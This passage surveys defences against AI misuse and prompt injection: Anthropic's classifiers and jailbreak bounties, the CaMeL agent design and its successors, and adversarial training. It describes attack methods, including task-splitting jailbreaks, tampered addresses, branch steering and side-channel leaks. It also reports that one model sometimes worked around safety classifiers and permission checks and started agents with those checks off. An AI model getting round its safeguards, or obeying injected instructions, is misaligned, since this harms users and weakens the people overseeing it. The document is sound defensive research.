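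Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that nothing dangerous had leaked, because older and weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that the company tried wrote the same demonstration. On this account, the bypass reached only the safety margin, the harmless behaviour that the system blocks so that a bypass can occur without reaching anything harmful. A wide margin makes this hard to see from outside, because it includes a lot of harmless behaviour, and anyone who elicits any of it can truthfully report having bypassed the safeguards.

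Anthropic trained a new classifier, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and in the tests of the twelve defences, retraining on known attacks did little against new ones. According to Anthropic, US government testers examined the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong.

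A public claim of a jailbreak also appeared just after the launch. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic drafted a severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak on four points:

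- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 regardless of its other scores. A jailbreak's level can therefore drop to 0 once weaker models can provide the same help. This rule is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor measure of how robust the classifiers are.

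### Fable 5.1 and divided tasks

Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September with the same two-stage screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than the company's less restricted Opus 5. Part of the reduction came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's job. The change again permitted much of what the June repair was meant to stop.

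Testers found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan, the firm that runs the bounties, used an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two, both borderline.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers divided a forbidden task into requests that were each harmless or educational, and never showed Fable the target or the purpose. Six of these sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only because a second, weaker model supplied the decisive steps.

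A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't reliably stop this, because no single conversation contains anything forbidden. Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have done about as well without Fable's help. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would test that.

The card also states that Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the top level of its scale. A critical jailbreak has to be easy to find as well as broad and powerful, so this statement might not rule out a universal jailbreak that took experts months to find and that they kept private.

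### Raising the attacker's cost

Anthropic said in June that universal jailbreaks of its classifiers will probably turn up eventually. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can notice and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. An attacker can't study Fable in private, the way Skylight studied its copy of the Cylance detector, and each blocked query gives Anthropic a sign of a possible attack.

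The plan depends on monitoring, so Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who would prefer that it didn't. A classifier has to decide while the user waits, but an investigator can take days, compare many conversations from one account, and search old traffic for a newly discovered technique. Monitoring might therefore catch an attacker who splits a harmful task into parts, if the attacker uses few accounts and doesn't do the part that reveals the purpose elsewhere.

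In October 2026 Anthropic described another monitoring layer in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

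At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5's self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most serious ones. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for misuse that both models missed. Self-assessment may also share a weakness with the model it monitors, since an input that gets Claude to help may also lead it to judge the help harmless. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is direct evidence that the layers don't all miss the same misuse.

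The value of late detection depends on the harm. A cyberattack run through an agent takes many steps, so closing the account halfway can stop it. But once a user has read dangerous information, it is too late to keep it from them.

A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests. No classifier can tell them apart, but access rules can, because they depend on the user's identity and authorisation. Giving Mythos 5 to vetted partners applies the principle of least privilege to people, and it lets the public model block more requests while these defenders still have a model they can use.

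### What testing hours can establish

Critics of this kind of defence object that a classifier is also a neural network, so it has the same weakness it is meant to protect against. The probe is a linear classifier, the type whose fragility is easiest to explain. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, but that protects a model only partly. The people behind the jailbreak of February 2025 and the British institute's progress in 2026 had no access to the weights.

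Bounty hours are a poor measure of the vulnerabilities that remain. A thousand hours is about two and a half weeks' work for ten people, which a criminal group that expects to profit could easily manage. The testers' skill matters more than their hours, as the institute got further in days than the public did in 100,000 attempts. The private bounty's 2,000 submissions all failed, but if each had the same independent chance of success, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 2,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

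The objection is weaker against the system as a whole than against any claim that the classifiers alone are secure. In Anthropic's comparison across models, the same automated attacker now achieves much less, and the outside testers needed days of skilled work to get narrow results. The system should therefore stop casual misuse and slow down experts. But these results don't put an upper limit on what a patient, well-funded group could do, and such a group might not attack the classifiers at all. Anthropic concedes in the June system card that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Someone who stole them could run the model on other computers without the probe, the classifiers or the monitoring.

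## CaMeL, an agent built to stop injected text from giving orders

Anthropic's classifiers look for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them. A prompt injection is often a request for something ordinary, such as sending an email, that does harm only because it comes from the wrong person. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, an agent design that defends against injections without trying to recognise them. One language model plans the agent's actions without reading anything an attacker could have written, and ordinary software checks where the data in each action came from.

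### Why SQL injection has a reliable fix

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on websites that use SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A carelessly written site builds database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types SQL into the surname box can get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The site sends the command with a gap for the surname and supplies the surname separately, so the command's structure is fixed and the database can only use the visitor's text as a surname.

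The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that the comparison with SQL injection misleads developers. David C, one of its technical directors, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such gap, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far without separating instructions from data. Developers can put markers around documents and train the model to respect the distinction, but the underlying system still lacks it. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be.

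David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with few privileges tricks into misusing its own privileges. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. A strict form of least privilege would give a model no more privileges than whoever supplied the text it is reading. That is safe but rules out much of what people want an assistant to do, such as answering email.

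### Two models and a plan written in advance

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, suggested a way to keep more of those tasks. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller made of ordinary software sits between them.

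If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model receives only the names. In other tasks, the controller may pass the privileged model an answer that the controller can check completely, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories, but never free text. Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

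CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The model writes this program from the user's request and descriptions of the tools, before the agent reads anything else. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program one step at a time and calls the tools.

### One request, tampered with in two ways

The CaMeL paper illustrates the design with a request that Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. A simplified plan might look like this:

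```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker who can edit the notes adds an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this instruction also chooses the next action and may obey it. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads it. Separating the two models is enough to stop this attack, because even if the instruction fools the quarantined model, that model can only return a title and an address, and no line of the program forwards the mailbox.

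Suppose the attacker replaces Bob's address with another one. The quarantined model correctly returns the address in the notes, the program runs as planned, and the document goes to the attacker. Separating the models protects the control flow (which tools run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values those tools receive). The CaMeL team found this flaw in the earlier pattern, and Willison agreed.

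CaMeL deals with it by attaching two labels to every value. One lists the value's sources, and the other lists its permitted readers. When the interpreter computes a new value $v$ from two others, $a$ and $b$, a natural rule for combining the labels is

$$\text{sources}(v) = \text{sources}(a) \cup \text{sources}(b), \qquad \text{readers}(v) = \text{readers}(a) \cap \text{readers}(b).$$

The address is therefore still labeled as coming from the notes, even though it has passed through a language model. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call. A policy for email might require that the address came from the user, or that its owner already has permission to read everything in the message. The attacker's address fails both conditions, so the interpreter refuses to send the message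 or asks the user to approve it. If Bob already has access to the document, the interpreter sends it to his real address without asking the user.

The labels don't show whether a value is true. If Bob doesn't have access yet, his real address fails the policy just as the forged one does, because both came from the same notes. The user sees the same question in either case and has to notice whether the address is wrong. If the attacker changes the title to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, the policy allows the call and Bob gets the wrong document.

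This kind of tracking is called information-flow control, and computer scientists developed it to stop secret data from reaching a program's public outputs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, trace it to work by Fenton in 1974 and Denning in 1976. CaMeL uses the list of readers to keep private data from reaching strangers, and the list of sources to keep strangers' data from reaching sensitive actions.

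### AgentDojo results

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) recounts that the first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the agent completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces. A revised version reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues describe the two injections that succeeded in the paper's tests. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker controlled. The other was a quirk of the benchmark, which counted an attack as successful because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word.

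Later tests by other researchers found greater drawbacks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policy checks off and on. Some runs under attack did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
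| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Turning the checks on nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only a handful of attacks, but this test understates the policies' value. In two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would never call, so separating the models was enough to stop the attack. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed texts, not adapted to CaMeL. An attacker who knew the design could falsify an account number, as in the example of Bob's address, and without policies nothing would stop the payment.

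In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It completed 49 tasks. In 22 others, the planning model's program didn't do what the user wanted, and a better model might have succeeded. CaMeL's policies caused nearly all of the other 26 failures. They blocked about half of the banking and Slack tasks but only one of the 20 travel tasks.

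With the policies on, these completion rates range from 38% to 77%, but they aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of tasks and different planning models. The benchmark has no user who can approve a blocked action, so a block counts as a failure. In daily use, some of the blocked tasks would go ahead once the user approved the action, but their security would then depend on the user's decision.

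### Tokens, time and policies

*AttriGuard* (2026) measured the cost in computation on AgentDojo tasks under attack. The figures are averages per task.

| Model | Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 11 seconds | 11,924 | 811 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 165 seconds | 126,572 | 22,727 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 14 seconds | 22,770 | 467 |
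| Llama-3.3 70B | CaMeL | 105 seconds | 89,720 | 3,242 |

The ratio depends heavily on what the undefended agent does. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that for agents that operate a computer through its screen, CaMeL used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. They also tried FIDES, a Microsoft design that also hides untrusted text from the planner but asks the planner for one action at a time. FIDES completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because the planner had to reprocess the whole history at every step.

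CaMeL also needs someone to write its policies. Nikolaou's group counted 28 policies for the AgentDojo tools that change something, plus rules for labelling the output of 46 more functions. Developers must also describe in advance exactly what each tool returns, because the planner writes code to handle the output without seeing it. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. The CaMeL team listed writing and maintaining policies among the design's main limitations.

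### When the quarantined model is wrong

CaMeL assumes that an attacker may control all of the quarantined model's output. The program can still act on that output, and the more decisions it bases on it, the more an attacker can influence.

In a computer-use agent, a planner without access to the screen has to include a branch for every anticipated situation, such as a login page or a cookie notice. At each branch, a quarantined model processes the screen and another checks whether the expected condition holds. Foerster's group found that AgentDojo plans contained about five tool calls on average, while plans for computer use contained 41. Roughly half of the steps in the computer-use plans were fallbacks that a given run never used.

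An attacker can exploit this through what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan contained a routine step for dismissing such notices, the quarantined model mistook the advertisement for one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation, but attacks got past both checks. Policies help little here, because a click at a given point on the screen could dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on what is displayed there.

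The plan still limits the damage, since the attacker can only choose among actions already in it. But the design greatly reduces the number of tasks completed. The paper reports that CaMeL kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, which means it completed 62 of 109 tasks when given five attempts at each. On the first attempt it completed 31, or 28%.

CaMeL keeps injected text from choosing actions, but a summary of a tampered document may still contain a false claim or an instruction addressed to the user. Willison warned in 2023 that an attacker could use the assistant's words to persuade someone to copy private data into a malicious website. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning what the agent shows the user for suspicious links and instructions. This scanner would be another detector that attackers could adapt to.

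### Leaks the labels miss

Information can also escape without passing through a labelled value, through what security engineers call side channels. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number. No request contains the secret, but the page's owner can learn it by counting the requests. Error messages and running times can reveal information in similar ways.

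Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's labelling. A program might start with two flags set to true. If a bank balance is above some amount, the program sets the first flag to false. If the first flag is still true, it sets the second to false. It then sends an email if the second flag is true. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would change the second flag. CaMeL's interpreter adds a label only when a line runs, so the second flag still counts as public and the email goes out. Anyone who receives it learns that the balance is high. Fenton described this problem in 1974.

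The software around the interpreter has a second leak. When a plan fails, a loop outside the label tracking requests a new one. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so repeated attempts could reveal that secret one bit at a time.

It is unclear how useful these leaks are to an attacker. In CaMeL the privileged model writes the program from the user's request, and an injection can't add lines to it, so the attacker needs a program that happens to contain the leak. The leaks still show that the guarantee is weaker than the design suggests. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that closes such gaps. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that its labels account for every influence of one value on another, except for what an observer can learn from a program's failure to finish.

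### Approvals and open-ended requests

When a policy denies a call, the agent usually asks the user for approval. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL team acknowledged the same risk two years later. The risk grows as the policies block more harmless requests, because users learn from needless questions that the questions don't matter. Tallam and Miller propose asking less often. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changes to the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any of the data was untrusted, and payments or outgoing email would need strong approval. They report no test of how users respond to this scheme.

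Some requests can't be planned without reading the document. "Pay the bill in this file" names an action and leaves the details to the file, but "Do what this file says" leaves the action to the file too, so a planner that hasn't read it can't determine which tools to call. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted user tasks by how much they specify and tested ten defences with adaptive attacks. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and asked the agent to follow the content. They add that people typically use agents for requests that leave something open.

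In one task in the banking tests, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some runs, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The file's text could determine only which of these branches ran, as the design requires, but the branches covered everything the agent could do. With the policy checks off, attacks on this task succeeded twice.

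Garby's group handled open-ended tasks by allowing exceptions. Their agent, Randori, lets the planner declare in the program that a particular untrusted value may feed a particular action. The planner has to declare these exceptions before the agent reads any real data, and it rehearses the program in a simulated world first. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay according to a file that the attacker had replaced. When the researchers removed the exceptions and retested two of the models, no attack succeeded, but Randori completed five or six fewer runs with each.

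Labels can't settle such a case, because the user has asked the agent to trust the document. The remaining options are to refuse the task, ask the user, or again rely on a detector to judge whether the content looks suspicious.

### Several agents working together

In many newer systems, one agent delegates parts of a job to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a system can be insecure even when every agent in it runs CaMeL.

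The paper's example has a coordinating agent, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. The user asks for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague. An attacker has placed an instruction in the database. The first two agents treat the database text as data, so their plans don't change. But the coordinator then includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats this request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the injected instruction and adds an email to the attacker. The paper proves that under mild assumptions this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data.

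The remedy resembles a parameterised query. In the team's extension, multi-CaMeL, one agent sends another a trusted instruction and, through a separate channel, a set of named values that the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels travel with the values. These are the results on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each figure and no policies in force:

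| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so this test can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. For a design like CaMeL, the proof about where untrusted text can go matters more than the zeros in the table. That proof assumes the interpreter tracks every dependency, and multi-CaMeL has the same gap with the two flags as CaMeL.

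The same study offers some evidence that the loss in performance shrinks as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Most of the failures happened because an agent had committed to a plan and then encountered something the plan didn't cover.

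### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so a plan can use up time and tokens, or change files, before a policy stops it at the last step. Nikolaou's group uses the fact that the plan is a program and examines it in advance. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a diagram of all the states it can pass through, and a standard verification tool then tests rules against every path. One such rule is

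$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{recipient\_tainted}) ,$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient came from an untrusted source. If some path breaks it, the tool returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. Most of the rest depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who has access to a file, so CaMeL still has to check them during the run. Rules about whole plans can also cover the order of actions. A security team could require approval before an agent disconnects a computer, or require that every incident report the agent opens is eventually closed. In a test of such rules, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen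 rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce a wider range of rules but gives little evidence about its resistance to attackers.

### Use outside the laboratory

The published evidence on CaMeL comes from benchmarks, and no company seems to have described using the full design in a product. Google has released the research code. The NCSC's article cites the paper as one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design.

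Some later designs give up part of the isolation to make an agent more useful. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that shows the planner short, filtered summaries of protected data, so some untrusted content can still reach it. Separate software must approve each action that affects the outside world, and the approval covers only that exact request, so changing the recipient afterwards voids it. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, compared with 68 with no defence, and 4 of 629 attacks succeeded. The attacks were AgentDojo's fixed ones, and an attacker who adapted to the summaries might do better.

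For now CaMeL suits agents with a few well-documented tools and predictable requests, such as one that files invoices from known suppliers. The company can write the policies once, and most plans will satisfy them without any need to ask the user. CaMeL is much less suited to a general assistant that answers whatever arrives in a mailbox, because that assistant's tasks depend on the incoming messages.

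## Deployed agents hardened by repeated attack and retraining

An agent that browses the web can't plan its clicks before it has seen the page, so a design like CaMeL suits it badly. Developers of browser and coding agents can instead let one model read everything and train it, round after round, to ignore instructions that don't come from the user. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, cite OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser and Google's on Gemini as examples. A round goes roughly like this:

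1. An automated attacker plants injections in simulated emails, web pages and files, and keeps the ones that hijack the current model.
2. The developer retrains the model on those injections.
3. Outside testers attack the retrained model, sometimes in public competitions.
4. The developer releases the model, usually with filters around it, and feeds newly found attacks into the next round.

This is the adversarial training used on image classifiers, with a language model in place of PGD. The goal is harder to reach than with jailbreaks, though, because refusing isn't enough. If an agent gave up whenever it read something odd, anyone could stop it from working with one strange sentence. He's group describes a standard reward for a training run on an attacked task as

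$$r = u\,(1 - a) ,$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and $a$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Both are otherwise 0. The agent earns the reward only if it takes what it needs from the tampered document and leaves the injected instruction alone.

Google says it runs a continuing search of this kind for Workspace, its office software. Specialised teams simulate attacks, and internal and external programmes search for and catalogue new types of injection, so that Google can improve its defences before criminals use the same methods.

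### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI now uses GPT-Red, a language model trained to break other models, as its attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company used about as much computation on it as on some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red trained alongside a varied group of defending models. Each practice scenario had its own threat model, which specified what GPT-Red could control, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing failures, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting attacks while still finishing their tasks. Once the defenders had learned to resist a trick, GPT-Red was no longer rewarded for it and had to find others.

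The finished attacker, GPT-Red, could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker predecessors for each model since GPT-5.3. The most robust version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI says the training did not harm the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but gives no figures for either claim.

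The 0.05% is less reassuring than it looks because GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 began to learn from it. GPT-Red can revise an attack after seeing the response, but it has not been trained to exploit GPT-5.6's particular weaknesses. Mądry's image classifier likewise resisted attacks computed against another network far better than attacks computed against itself. A fairer test of GPT-5.6 would use a new attacker trained against it.

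The figure also covers direct injections, which usually means instructions in the prompt itself. For injections in third-party material, OpenAI says only that its newest model gets more than 97% right on several benchmarks for browsing and developer tools, so the failure rate could still be many times higher than 0.05%. One family of direct attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and, according to OpenAI, less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

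GPT-Red seems to be a strong attacker. In a copy of a public injection contest, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. In the study of twelve defences, however, the human contestants together beat more challenges than the automated search. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts either side had in its comparison, so the two results don't settle whether people or machines are better at finding attacks.

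### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's system cards include results from an outside test. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. With the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers, it built a benchmark from the competition results. The version Anthropic used for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. A successful attack does something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

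These attacks were developed against other models and are not adjusted to the model under test. Choosing attacks that transfer well only partly makes up for this weakness.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Each figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in that many attempts. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with the misuse classifiers on but without safeguards specific to prompt injection. The most resistant model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% chance of being compromised within 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public interfaces, which may have had extra protection.

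The average for Fable 5.1 combines very different rates for different kinds of agent. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used other tools.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark can't be compared. In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*. By September its score was 4.8%. Models that competitors have attacked directly do worse on the resulting benchmark, so Anthropic had stopped reporting some older models, which let it add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. It had also begun requiring outside testers to leave the misuse classifiers on. The higher score is probably due more to the new attacks than to Opus 5 itself.

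Progress between models has been uneven too. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7. In September, it reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

### Tests with an adaptive attacker

Tests in which the attacker adapts are less reassuring, at least for models from early 2026. The blog Superalign reproduces results from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with an automated attacker called Shade.

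| Agent | Attempts | Injection safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use through the screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Computer use through the screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Computer use through the screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Coding with limited tools | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Coding with limited tools | 200 | On | 0% |

The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards reduced the number of successful attacks by three, which could be chance. The gap between the two kinds of agent is much too large to be chance. It also matches the pattern in the Gray Swan results, and a screen full of text and buttons gives an attacker more ways to mislead a model than a terminal does.

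Some adaptive attacks on coding agents have succeeded, though rarely. Digital Applied (2026) reports another coding test from Anthropic's June card, in which the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. These are probably shares of attempts rather than of scenarios, because a share of scenarios as small as 0.41% would need more than 240 scenarios. If each attempt on Fable 5 independently had a 0.41% chance of success, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

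For browser agents, The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. This result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2% of scenarios, for attackers no better than the one in the test.

### Filters around the model

Anthropic's products add two layers of defense that the benchmark left out. Probes inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction. In Claude Code, a coding agent, a classifier also examines the actions the model is about to take and blocks those that look dangerous. Either layer can stop an attack on its own, whereas the probe and classifier that screen for misuse must both work to stop one. Because the two layers check different things, an injection written like an ordinary office note might get past the probes and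 still cause an action that the classifier blocks.

The second layer works only if the agent's actions actually go through it. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. In a few cases, the model started further agents with the checks switched off. In every case, it was trying to finish the user's task, and no attacker was involved. An injection that presents a harmful action as a necessary step in the task might exploit the same tendency. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't check, and forged claims of authority are a common kind of injection.

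When the misuse classifiers fire, the older Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5.1. In the Gray Swan test this happened in about half of the coding runs, and Opus 4.8 handled 23% of all runs. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs on Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 on Fable 5.1. These rates are nearly identical, but five successes are too few to reveal anything but a huge difference. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the card, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. A safeguard against malicious users may therefore sometimes move an innocent user's task to a model that is easier to hijack.

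### How failure rates grow with attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% after 100 attempts to 99.996% after 1,000. Even a rate this low is poor protection against a sender who can try all day. Published success rates for repeated attempts differ from those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The results for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, come from an earlier Gray Swan test that The Decoder reported.

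| Model | Attempts | Reported | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The main reason for the shortfall is that some targets are easier than others. Suppose every attack succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and fails in the other 99. The average success rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a thousand. The figures for Opus 4.5 fit a milder version of this. If 37% of its cases could not be broken at all and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. Three results aren't enough to prove this explanation, since a gradual spread of difficulty would fit them too. If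 difficulty is spread gradually, an attacker with 10,000 attempts would get a good deal further than one with 100, but no further if 37% of cases can't be broken.

For Fable 5.1, the prediction is based on the five successes in 7,124 runs, about 0.07%, and it matches. With so few successes, there is hardly any repetition to show whether they cluster.

Later attempts may also be more likely to succeed than the first, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. But if a defender notices the early failures and blocks the sender, later attempts become less likely to succeed or are prevented altogether. Benchmarks with fixed attacks don't measure either effect.

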